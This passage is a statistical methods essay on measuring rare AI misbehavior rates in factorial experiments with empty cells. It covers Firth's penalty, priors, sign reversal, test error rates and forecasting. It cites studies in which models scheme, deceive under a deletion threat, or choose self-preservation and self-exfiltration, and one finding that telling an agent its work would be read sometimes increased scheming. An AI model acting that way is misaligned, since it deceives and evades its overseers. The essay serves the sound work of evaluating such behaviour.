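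The larger doubt is whether effects measured at a misbehavior rate of 59% also apply at 3%. They do only if the added text does not interact with the other factors, and that interaction is as hard to measure as the one the researcher was trying to avoid measuring. If the odds ratio of 47 held at the natural baseline, removing the threat of deletion would lower the rate from 3% to about 0.07%. Checking this would take about 4,500 rollouts just to have a good chance of seeing one instance of misbehavior.

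There are reasons to doubt it in this case. In its reasoning, the model cited the added text to justify deception, so the text may have created a new route to scheming instead of amplifying an existing one. The behavior also depended on details that should not matter much to a model with a stable goal. According to the researchers' summary, removing one file-editing tool cut the rate from 59% to 7% (the paper's abstract gives a different figure), but with all tools removed the rate was 63%. Other models responded to the tools differently.

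A researcher can partly test the assumption by raising the baseline in several unrelated ways and to several levels. If the threat's odds ratio is similar with each prompt and doesn't change as the baseline falls from 60% to 30% to 10%, it is more plausible that the same ratio holds at 1%. If the odds ratio varies, the study still shows that the threat can matter, which may be enough to justify a safeguard, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary use.

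### Selecting scenarios that produce scheming

Researchers can also raise the rates by choosing scenarios instead of editing prompts. For SchemeArena, Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models schemed during a trial. This filter removes many of the scenarios that would produce only zeros, but the rates then describe only the scenarios that were kept.

Suppose half of all candidate scenarios never produce scheming, and the other half produce it in 20% of runs with any model. The average rate is 10%. Each scenario in the second half passes the filter with probability 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%, and the rest never pass. New runs on the selected scenarios therefore produce scheming 20% of the time, twice the average for the candidates. The filter inflates the rate only because scenarios differ. If every candidate had the same rate of 10%, about a third would pass, and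 the rate in new runs would still be 10%.

A filter can also exaggerate the effect of a factor. Ruan and colleagues selected scenarios with the goal switched on, so they were more likely to keep those where the goal increases scheming. In the selected scenarios, adding the goal raised scheming from 22–32% to 74–81% in four of the five models tested. With a difference this large, the goal almost certainly increases scheming, but the effect would probably be smaller in the unfiltered candidates. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. The filter didn't use pressure, so this small effect may partly reflect the choice of scenarios.

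Reporting the share of candidate scenarios that passed makes the misbehavior rates easier to interpret. If 30% passed and the selected scenarios have a misbehavior rate of 25%, the rate across all candidates is at least 7.5%, because the discarded ones can't have a rate below zero.

The results also depend on the judge that scores the runs. Ruan and colleagues compared theirs with human labels and report an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) of 83.03%, and a recall (the share of real scheming that it flagged) of 100%. The judge must have flagged every run in the comparison, because with perfect recall, any correctly cleared run would make the accuracy higher than the precision. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the judge can recognize a run without scheming, and a measurement near zero depends on that ability. Some of the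 22% to 32% scheming without a goal or pressure could be false positives. Such errors can also let scenarios through the filter. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of runs without scheming, a scenario in which no model ever schemes would pass about 19% of the time.

### Forecasting rare behavior from more frequent behavior

If misbehavior rates differ across scenarios or prompts, the pattern among the highest rates can help predict what a larger sample would contain. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this to forecast failures that appear only when a model handles far more queries than its developers tested.

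They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one output for that query shows the behavior. A query with a probability of 0.5% usually looks safe when tested once, but it differs from one with a probability of zero. The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
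2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
3. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger sample would contain.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts a straight line for many distributions. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 5%. Then −ln p falls from 4.6 to 3.0, a factor of 0.65. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 28%.

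Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

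They also tested whether some system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking, self-preservation or self-exfiltration (copying itself or important information elsewhere) in questions with two possible answers. The most relevant results for an empty cell come from test sets where no system prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the other. In those sets, forecasts of the misaligned answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

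Even an estimate that is off by a factor of 11 can be good enough to decide whether a behavior is likely to appear among a million users. In these tests, the larger sample was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Answers to two-option questions may also differ from what an agent does when it has to find the harmful action itself.

The method needs misbehavior probabilities above zero, so it can't start from a condition that produced no misbehavior. Jones and colleagues mostly read the probabilities directly from the model, which works when the target output is a fixed sentence or a choice between two answers. When they had to sample outputs instead, they generated 100 per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior. For an agent scenario, that could mean tens of thousands of rollouts. An experiment that runs one scenario 100 times gives only one elicitation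 probability, which isn't enough to fit a line.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forecasting, which predicts when failures will emerge at scale, from directly estimating the probability of one rare event. Comparing cells requires direct estimates. The forecasts also assume new queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Adding or removing a threat changes that distribution, so a line fitted to scenarios with the threat can't predict the misbehavior rate without it.

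## How far the chosen assumption decides the answer

A researcher who can't run more rollouts or use a different scenario has to assume something about how large effects tend to be in order to estimate an effect's size in log-odds. Most software has a default assumption built in, such as Firth's penalty or a standard prior, and statisticians disagree about whether the default is harmless. *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, responds to Sander Greenland's worry that users will defend their results by saying they followed an accepted default. Gelman agrees that this is a problem, but he thinks very weak priors are a poor default because they give noisy estimates or lead researchers to leave out predictors that might matter.

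### The same counts under different assumptions

In the invented data, the threat without the goal instruction raised misbehavior from 0 to 6 events in 100 rollouts. Suppose the threat's effect β has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the log-odds in the threat cell have a flat prior. At the peak of the posterior, the fitted number of events in the empty cell is β/s², and the fitted numbers in the two cells add up to six. A larger s therefore puts the fitted rate in the empty cell closer to zero and makes the effect larger:

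| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable effect | Odds ratio | Fitted rate without the threat | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.3% | 1 to 17 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 14 | 0.42% | 2 to 600 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 130 | 0.05% | 6 to about 10 billion |

Under all three priors, the threat probably increases misbehavior, but the estimated odds ratios differ by a factor of 35. The most diffuse prior gives by far the largest estimate. Winkler and colleagues note that analysts often choose a diffuse prior to be conservative, but here it is conservative only in that it assumes little.

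The interaction is just as sensitive. A simple way to vary the assumption is to add the same number to the events and to the non-events in all four cells:

| Added to every count | Interaction | 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.1 | −8.5 to 4.3 |
| 0.5 (Firth's method) | −0.7 | −3.8 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −2.5 to 2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −1.6 to 2.1 |

Adding two is roughly what the Agresti-Coull interval does for a single rate, and here it changes the sign of the interaction. The interval for the interaction also shrinks from about 13 units to less than 4, although the experiment still has only 400 rollouts. Every interval includes zero, so these data can't determine the interaction whichever estimate is used. If a paper reported only one of the four estimates, readers couldn't see how much the estimate depends on the chosen assumption.

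The choice of prior matters much less for coefficients that separation does not affect. In his appendix, Rainey simulated 500 observations with a separating predictor and a second predictor, correlated with the first, whose true coefficient was 0.5. When he varied the scale of a Cauchy prior from 1 to 10, the average estimate of that coefficient stayed between 0.38 and 0.51, even with very strong correlations and very large separating effects. So a researcher who checks several priors can focus on the effects that involve the empty cell.

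### Evidence of an effect from a cell with no events

A default can also give an effect the wrong sign, as Firth's method did in the earlier comparison of 50 events in 10,000 rollouts with none in 50. Liam Beiser-McGrath's *Separation and rare events* (2020) shows that this happens in large data sets when both the outcome and the condition being studied are rare.

Suppose k of N observations in the larger group are events, and none of the m observations in the smaller group are. With only these two groups, Firth's method adds half an event and half a non-event to each. The larger group keeps the higher estimated rate only if

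(k + ½)/(N + 1) > ½/(m + 1)

When m is small, the added half event raises the smaller group's rate a lot, while the larger group's rate hardly changes.

Beiser-McGrath illustrates this with data on wars between pairs of countries. There were 62 wars in 454,814 observations where at most one of the two countries had nuclear weapons, and none in 805 observations where both did. After the addition, the estimated rate of war is 0.014% in the first group and 0.062% in the second. Firth's method therefore suggests that war is about 4.5 times as likely when both countries have nuclear weapons. (He gives a factor of six, which comes from rounded rates.)

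He then varied the counts in hypothetical data, always with no events in the smaller group. When that group had 50 non-events and the larger group had 50 events and 1,000 non-events, Firth's method and a Cauchy prior gave similar negative effects. When the larger group had 100,000 non-events instead, the estimate under the Cauchy prior moved toward zero but stayed negative, while the estimate under Firth's method became positive, with about 92% of the area under its profile likelihood above zero. The formula for Firth's method gives −1.6 in the first case and +3.0 in the second, with the sign changing at 5,100 non-events.

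His main example asks whether economic sanctions lead to war, using about 370,000 observations of 12,268 pairs of countries from 1951 to 1999. None of the 32 wars occurred in the 26 observations in which one country began sanctions against the other. Firth's method gave sanctions a coefficient of 5.37, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 7.37, so they appeared to multiply the odds of war by more than 200. With Cauchy priors and full posterior sampling, the coefficient was −0.1 and the interval ran from −4.9 to 4.3, which is close to the prior. Adding control variables lowered the Firth estimate to 4.07 and widened its interval to include zero.

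The same thing could easily happen in research on misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 10,000 ordinary rollouts and in none of 100 staged ones, where testers have built a situation to tempt it. Firth's method gives an estimated rate of 0.055% for ordinary rollouts and 0.50% for staged ones. The estimated effect of staging is +2.2 on the log-odds scale, an odds ratio of about nine. If the 100 rollouts had instead tested a new safeguard, the estimate from the same numbers would be that the safeguard makes misbehavior about nine times as likely.

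| Comparison | Larger group | Empty group | Events expected in the empty group at the larger group's rate | Effect under Firth's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and war | 62 in 454,814 | 0 in 805 | 0.11 | +1.5 |
| Sanctions and war | 32 in 368,513 | 0 in 26 | 0.002 | +5.4 |
| Staging and misbehavior | 5 in 10,000 | 0 in 100 | 0.05 | +2.2 |

The fourth column gives a quick check for sign reversal. Rearranging the inequality shows that the sign reverses when the empty group would have had fewer than about half an event at the larger group's rate. Then an empty group is the most likely result even if the condition has no effect, so the data provide almost no information about the effect and the penalty determines the sign. In the staging example, the estimate would turn negative only after 909 staged rollouts without misbehavior.

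### Why a neutral-looking prior takes sides

Firth's penalty equals Jeffreys' prior, which treats events and non-events alike. But Beiser-McGrath points out that it is informative about effects, because the density it gives an effect depends on the intercept. The density is higher when the log-odds in each cell are closer to zero. If the intercept is −9, roughly its value in the war data, an effect of +2 puts the second group at −7 and an effect of −2 puts it at −11. Since −7 is closer to zero, the prior density is about seven times higher for the positive effect. A prior centered at zero and independent of the intercept gives both effects the same density, so even weak evidence for a negative effect keeps the estimate negative.

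Jeffreys' prior in this two-group model treats the two rates as unrelated. If we take the ordinary misbehavior rate of 0.05% as known, the prior gives a 98.6% probability that the staged rate is higher, because most possible rates are above 0.05%. The 100 staged rollouts without misbehavior lower this probability to about 75%, which is not enough to overcome the prior.

*Causally Sound Priors for Binary Experiments* (2023) argues against this kind of independence in general, because two rates from the same experiment are usually related. A researcher who learns that a model misbehaves in one of 2,000 ordinary rollouts would normally lower her estimate of the rate in staged rollouts too. Putting the prior on the log odds ratio links the two rates by keeping them close together unless the effect is large.

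*A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) reanalyzes 39 tests from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, once with independent beta priors on the two rates and once with priors on the log-odds scale. The two approaches sometimes give starkly different Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The paper recommends the log-odds scale as the default, partly because independent priors overstate the evidence when observed rates are extreme.

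When two conditions each produce no misbehavior in 100 rollouts, the comparison between their rates depends almost entirely on the prior. With independent uniform priors, the data favor equal rates over unequal ones by 51 to 1, because two unrelated rates would rarely both be near zero. With a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on the log odds ratio and a prior for the average log-odds centered near a 1% rate, the Bayes factor is close to 1. The second answer seems clearly better, since an experiment with no events provides little evidence about whether one rate is ten times the other.

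Unequal groups can also produce the pattern that Rainey criticized in 2016, where Jeffreys' prior shrinks an estimate more than a highly skeptical prior does. Suppose 60 of 10,000 rollouts show misbehavior without a safeguard and none of 100 do with it. A normal prior with standard deviation 1 is very skeptical, giving only a 5% probability to odds ratios above 7 or below 1/7. With this prior, the estimated log odds ratio for the safeguard is −0.40, but with Firth's method, which uses Jeffreys' prior, it is only −0.20.

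With equal cells, Jeffreys' prior is less restrictive. For the threat's effect in the invented data, Firth's estimate is 2.63, twice the estimate from the same skeptical prior. Its profile interval, from 0.5 to 7.5, has about the same upper limit as the interval from a normal prior with standard deviation 3. The penalty's strength therefore depends on the design, and a researcher can't state it without describing that design.

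### How much the sign reversal matters

Most designed experiments are safe from a reversal between two cells. Firth's method gives the empty cell a higher estimated rate than a cell with k events only if the empty cell has fewer rollouts and the other cell has more than about 2k + 1 times as many. That ratio is 3 for one event and 11 for five, so a reversal can't happen when the cells are the same size. The risk is greater when researchers compare a small set of tests with a large log of ordinary use, or pool experiments of very different sizes.

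The true rate in the empty cell may also be higher than the ordinary rate. None of the 100 staged rollouts showed misbehavior, but the one-sided upper limit on their rate is 3.0%, or 60 times the ordinary rate. Someone who built the scenarios to provoke misbehavior might reasonably expect a higher rate there. Beiser-McGrath accepts that researchers may hold such a belief, for example because they think a case would eventually turn up there, but he asks them to state that the result comes from their prior.

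This justifies the point estimate better than it justifies the significance test. In the sanctions data, the interval from Firth's method excludes zero, although the 26 observations would have contained no war 99.8% of the time if sanctions had no effect. The data therefore contain no evidence for the coefficient, but a reader who sees that it is significant will assume they do.

Independent priors centered at zero protect the sign of the estimated effect only if the model has a coefficient for the difference between the groups. Beiser-McGrath notes in a footnote that the sign can still reverse if the model drops the intercept and gives each group its own coefficient. A prior centered at zero then pulls each group's rate toward 50%, as Firth's method does. With a log-F(1,1) prior on both group coefficients, this approach is identical to Firth's, and the estimated staging effect is again +2.2.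 With the same prior on the difference and no prior on the intercept, the estimate is −0.17.

For interactions, the sign of the maximum likelihood estimate is probably not worth preserving. Suppose the four cells have 0 events with neither factor, 1 with the threat, 1 with the goal instruction and 20 with both, in 100 rollouts each. The maximum likelihood estimate of the interaction is −∞, and a prior centered at zero on the interaction alone would keep the estimate negative. But if the factors did not interact, the expected count in the cell with neither factor would be only about 0.04, so the lack of events there is no evidence of a negative interaction. Firth's method gives +1.7, with a Wald interval from −1.9 to 5.3, so neither sign has much support. Methods can therefore disagree about the sign of an interaction even when all cells have the same number of rollouts, although equal numbers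 do prevent them from reversing the order of two cells' estimated rates.

### Choosing the assumption for a particular study

Default priors are most open to objection when nobody has checked what they imply for the design at hand. Researchers can check this before collecting data, because they know the planned cell sizes and have at least a rough idea of the rates. Beiser-McGrath wants them to justify the prior in advance, ideally from theory and earlier evidence. The written plan needs to state how the factors are coded as well as the center and scale of each prior, since the same prior can have different effects under different codings.

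He also suggests that if an effect can only go in one direction, researchers can give the other direction a probability of zero. This is risky in misbehavior experiments. Hopman and colleagues found that telling an agent its work would be read later sometimes increased scheming, and a prior that allowed oversight only to reduce scheming would have ruled out that result.

The plan can also name two or three alternative priors, so that the researcher can't choose them after seeing which ones give similar results. For the threat's effect in the invented data, standard deviations of 1, 2.5 and 10 would be enough to show readers that the effect's direction is fairly certain but its size isn't. If a decision depends on whether the odds ratio is above 10, some of these priors put the best estimate above 10 and others below it, so the researcher needs either more events or a good argument for one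 of the priors.

That argument would have to be based on the sizes of similar effects in other experiments. Raw estimates from those experiments are too spread out to use directly, because they contain sampling error as well as real differences. *Default informative priors for effect sizes* (2021) simulates how much low-powered studies exaggerate effects. The median simulated estimate was 1.23 times the true effect, and one in ten was more than 5.4 times the true effect.

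A researcher can remove part of this excess by subtracting the variance due to sampling error. If earlier threat effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale and a typical standard error of 1, the true effects have a standard deviation of about √(1.5² − 1²), or 1.1. This correction assumes that the earlier studies are a fair sample, so even 1.1 may be too wide if researchers mostly published large effects or tuned their scenarios. Papers that report every factor tested, including those with no visible effect, are therefore the most useful source for a prior.

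## Do the methods keep their promised error rates

The choice of prior or penalty mostly affects how large an effect looks, while the choice of test can decide whether a researcher reports an effect at all. Suppose 100 rollouts without a threat produce no misbehavior and 100 rollouts with a threat produce five events. Six tests of the threat's effect give very different p-values:

| Test | p-value for 0 against 5 events | Fewest events against an empty cell that give p < 0.05 |
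|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.008 | 3 |
| Score | 0.024 | 4 |
| Penalized likelihood ratio (Firth) | 0.025 | 5 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.059 | 6 |
| Wald with Firth's estimate | 0.10 | 8 |
| Ordinary Wald | 0.99 | no number is enough |

With 50 rollouts per cell, the thresholds in the last column are the same, except that the penalized likelihood ratio test needs only four events.

The tests differ because they measure the distance from "no effect" in different ways. The likelihood ratio test compares the best fits with and without an effect, and a rate of exactly zero fits an empty cell perfectly. The score test uses the pooled rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the difference between the cells has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so the observed difference of 5 points is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Fisher's test calculates how often all five events would fall in the same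 cell if there were no effect, and the answer is 5.9% of the time. The Wald test with Firth's estimate divides a log odds ratio of 2.45 by a standard error of 1.49. The empty cell contributes about nine tenths of the variance behind that standard error, because its only event is the half event that the method adds.

A researcher who uses a strict 0.05 threshold would therefore report an effect with three of these tests and no effect with the other three, from the same five events. If the researcher chose the test after seeing the results, they could report either conclusion.

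### False alarms and missed effects with equal cells

For two cells of 100 independent rollouts each, the binomial distribution gives each test's exact false positive rate. The last column shows each test's power when the true misbehavior rates are 0.5% without the threat and 6% with it.

| Test at the 5% level | False positives, both rates 1% | Both 2% | Both 3% | Both 5% | Power, 0.5% against 6% |
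|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.9% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 6.5% | 76% |
| Score | 1.4% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 65% |
| Penalized likelihood ratio | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 57% |
| Fisher's exact | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 42% |
| Wald with Firth's estimate | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 24% |
| Ordinary Wald | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 9% |

The likelihood ratio test detects real effects more often than the other tests, but it produces up to almost twice the promised rate of false positives. At a true rate of 2%, about half of these false positives come from results with three events in one cell and none in the other. Fisher's test never exceeds a 5% false positive rate, but it detects the real effect less than half the time. The two Wald tests rarely give false positives when rates are near zero because they rarely reject the null hypothesis there at all.

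The score test looks like the best compromise for comparing two equal cells at these rates. A researcher who needs a guarantee that the error rate won't exceed the promised level can use Boschloo's test.

These results don't hold for the interaction. In the invented data, only four tables are possible given the totals. Both likelihood ratio tests, the score test and the Wald test with Firth's estimate would reject if the cell with neither factor had two or three events. For two events, their p-values are between 0.02 and 0.05. Without an interaction, these tests would reject 7.7% of the time given the totals, and the exact test would reject 0.3% of the time. With so few possible tables, no test that either always or never rejects a given table can have an error rate close to 5%.

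### Why studies of Firth's method disagree

Rainey found the opposite problem with Wald tests based on Firth's estimate: they rejected true null hypotheses far too often. His 150 simulated scenarios each test the effect of one on/off factor. He drew their features at random:

- 50, 100 or 1,000 observations in total
- 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 observations with the factor switched on
- an intercept between −5 and 0 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to rates from 0.7% to 50%
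- up to six control variables, with correlations of up to 0.5 among the predictors

He kept scenarios in which the outcome almost always varied and the data were separated at least 30% of the time for some effect between −5 and 5. He then estimated each rejection rate from 2,500 simulated data sets, so its simulation error is at most about one percentage point.

When the factor had no effect, the score test rejected about 5% of the time, whether separation was common or not. The likelihood ratio test's rejection rate ranged from about 2.5% to 10% and was highest where separation was relatively unlikely. This test had slightly more power than the score test. Wald tests with the Cauchy prior of Gelman and colleagues rejected only about 2% of the time when there was no effect, and they missed more real effects. With Firth's penalty, the false positive rate was 25% or more in many scenarios and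 often reached 50% where separation was common.

Unequal groups can explain at least part of this. In one scenario that Rainey describes in detail, the factor was on for five observations and off for 995. Suppose instead that ten observations have the factor, the comparison group is large enough to show that its rate is 2%, and the factor has no effect. If one of the ten has an event, Firth's method estimates their rate as 1.5 events in 11, or 14%. The Wald test gives p = 0.03, compared with p = 0.19 for the ordinary likelihood ratio test. At a true rate of 2%, a group of ten contains at least one event 18% of the time, so the Wald test's false positive rate is 18%.

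Rainey also reports that in some scenarios the Wald test with Firth's penalty rejected the null hypothesis every time the data were separated. He connects this with the behavior Beiser-McGrath described, as in the data on sanctions and war.

With equal groups, the same test can be too cautious. Siino, Fasola and Muggeo, in *Inferential tools in penalized logistic regression for small and sparse data*, simulated 5,000 data sets for each setting, with an event rate of 73% and an on/off factor that was on for about half of the observations. When the factor had no effect, Firth's method gave these false positive rates:

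| Test with Firth's method | 20 observations | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| Wald with corrected standard error | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Penalized likelihood ratio | 3.9% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Penalized score | 4.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Siino and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the usual standard error formula. It inverts the Fisher information, as in ordinary maximum likelihood, and ignores that the penalty makes the estimates vary less between samples. Their corrected formula, a sandwich estimator, also uses the curvature of the penalized log-likelihood. With 20 observations and a true effect of 0.5, it reduced the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 99.0% to 95.4%.

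The correction can change a conclusion. In a study of 46 patients with bone cancer, one predictor separated the data. Its usual Wald interval ran from −5.5 to 0.6, while the corrected interval ran from −4.6 to −0.3 and excluded zero. The penalized likelihood ratio interval also excluded zero but was much wider, from −7.4 to −0.2.

The correction hardly helps in large cells with few events. For 0 against 5 events in 100 rollouts each, it lowers the Wald p-value only from 0.101 to 0.097. The penalty is a small part of the information in a cell of 100 rollouts, so the uncorrected standard error was already nearly right. The main problem is that the log-likelihood is asymmetric when a cell has no events, and no standard error can represent that.

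### Tests and intervals based on the penalized likelihood

Rainey tested the likelihood ratio only without a penalty and Firth's penalty only with Wald tests, so his comparison omits the penalized likelihood ratio test, which Heinze and Schemper found often preferable to the Wald test. His results are a strong argument against using the Wald p-value from a Firth fit in an unbalanced study, but they don't show how the penalized likelihood ratio test would have performed in the same scenarios.

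Other comparisons support the reply. Heinze (2006), in *A comparative investigation of methods for logistic regression*, found that profile intervals had excellent coverage and more power than exact intervals on separated and nearly separated clinical data. In the calculation for two cells of 100, the penalized test also had more power than Fisher's, at 57% compared with 42%.

Šinkovec and colleagues give detailed coverage figures from their comparison of Firth's method with ridge regression. They simulated 27 settings, with 1,000 data sets each:

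- 80, 200 or 500 observations, with events in about 10%
- 7, 10 or 15 predictors, many of them correlated
- a main on/off predictor that was on for 80% of observations and multiplied the odds by 2, 4 or 8

Separation occurred in 0.2% to 82.2% of data sets, depending on the setting. Two models were fitted in each setting, one with five predictors that had no effect and one without them, which gives 54 coverage rates per method.

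| Method for the 95% interval | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Firth, profile interval | near 95% | 97.9% |
| Ridge, with their own tuning rule | 89.7% | 98.7% |
| Ridge, tuned by cross-validation | 26.6% | 98.4% |
| Ridge, tuned by Akaike's information criterion | 19% | 98.3% |

The coverage of Firth's profile intervals differed from 95% by more than simulation error in 11 of the 54 cases, and it was too high in all 11. Ordinary ridge tuning did so badly because it can set the penalty close to zero when the data are separated, and its intervals don't account for the uncertainty in the penalty. The paper's own rule accounts for that uncertainty by averaging over 100 resampled data sets, but its coverage still differed from 95% by more than simulation error in half the cases.

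Confidence intervals can have good overall coverage but still miss the true effect too rarely at one end and too often at the other. Šinkovec and colleagues found this imbalance in both Firth's intervals and their own ridge intervals. It matters when a researcher uses just one end, for example to say that a threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by at least some number.

### Effects too large for a finite interval

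Good coverage in simulations doesn't rule out a failure at more extreme effects. Kosmidis and Firth point out that, in an experiment of fixed size, the upper limit of an interval from Firth's method can't exceed a certain maximum, so the intervals never contain a true effect above it. A higher confidence level raises that maximum but can't remove it.

Coverage usually fails well before the true effect reaches that highest limit, because the results that give the highest limits are improbable. Suppose the true misbehavior rate is 6% with a threat, and there are 100 rollouts in each cell. As the rate without the threat falls, the true effect grows, and the coverage of Firth's 95% intervals changes as follows:

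| True rate without the threat | True log odds ratio | Wald coverage | Profile coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.2 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.03% | 5.4 | 70% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 6.5 | under 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.001% | 8.8 | 0% | practically 0% |

A baseline rate of one in 10,000 is quite possible for a model that almost never misbehaves without a threat. At that rate, the profile interval still works but the Wald interval is useless. At one in 100,000, both fail, even though the data would usually look the same, with no events in one cell and about six in the other.

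In the SAS simulation with a true odds ratio of almost nine million, the highest upper limit from Firth's method in any of the 1,000 data sets was 111,317. The intervals therefore missed the true value every time, although the SAS manual presents the results as favorable to Firth's method. All the intervals did correctly show a large effect, since no lower limit was below 10.

Ordinary likelihood ratio intervals and exact intervals avoid the problem because they have no upper limit when the baseline cell is empty and the other cell has events. Bayesian intervals with a proper prior have the problem because their limits are always finite. A Bayesian would answer that the prior gives such extreme effects very little probability, and that an interval should be right on average over plausible effects rather than for every conceivable one. This defense is reasonable if the prior describes what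 researchers believe about the effect, but weaker if it is a default that nobody has compared with the rates being studied.

### What a simulation of a factorial experiment would need

None of these studies closely matches a balanced factorial experiment with 50 to 100 rollouts per cell. Rainey comes closest to comparing two such cells in the scenarios where the factor is on for 50 of 100 observations, but he reports them together with much less balanced scenarios. The study by Siino and colleagues has roughly equal groups but frequent events. The one by Šinkovec and colleagues has rarer events, but only a fifth of the observations are in the smaller group. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* simulates only 5 to 20 expected events in 100 to 3,000 observations, which is close to the floor of zero events, but the factor is on for just 5% to 20% of observations.

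The lack of a match matters because results depend heavily on the design. *A comprehensive review of bias reduction methods for logistic regression* (Stolte, Herbrandt and Ligges, 2024) could not make a general recommendation because earlier simulations used very different settings and sometimes contradicted each other. Most studies that included Firth's estimator found it the best choice for reducing bias. But the review's findings apply only to data sets without separation, unless a study explicitly covered it.

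A simulation for misbehavior experiments would have to include baseline rates well below 1%, perhaps as low as 0.001%, because the Wald and profile intervals fail at different points in that range. It would also have to test interactions, which Rainey did not simulate. He defines separation as a single factor perfectly predicting the outcome, though he argues that his reasoning extends to combinations of factors. To measure the false positive rate for an interaction, the simulation should keep the true interaction at zero and vary the main effects, because they determine how many events each cell has. To measure power and coverage, it should include both positive and negative interactions, because an empty baseline cell limits the two very differently.

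Running the same scenarios repeatedly can affect the error rate more than the choice of test does. Suppose each cell has ten different scenarios, run ten times each, and a scenario produces misbehavior either in every run or in none. If 2% of scenarios produce misbehavior in both conditions, there is a 30% chance that exactly one of the two cells contains any events. That cell then has at least ten events and the other has none, so even Fisher's test, which assumes independent rollouts, gives a false positive rate of about 30%. The correlation in real experiments is probably much weaker, but a simulation with only independent rollouts would not show this problem.

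The simulation also needs a rule for handling separated data sets. According to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, results from small samples reflect both the inaccuracy of the estimates and the way the researchers handled separation. Leaving out every data set with an infinite estimate would remove the experiments at issue, those in which a condition produced no misbehavior. Every result should therefore include the number and share of separated data sets, as well as separate coverage for the upper and lower ends of the intervals.

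Researchers may also respond to an empty cell by collecting more data, so a realistic simulation should include that response. *Bring More Data!* simulated adding observations until separation disappeared, starting from samples of 80, 200 or 500. This strategy had adequate precision and error rates but was less efficient than using Firth's method on the original sample. However, the overall event rate in these simulations was 10% or 25%, while at a baseline misbehavior rate of 0.01%, a researcher would need 10,000 rollouts on average to see the first event.
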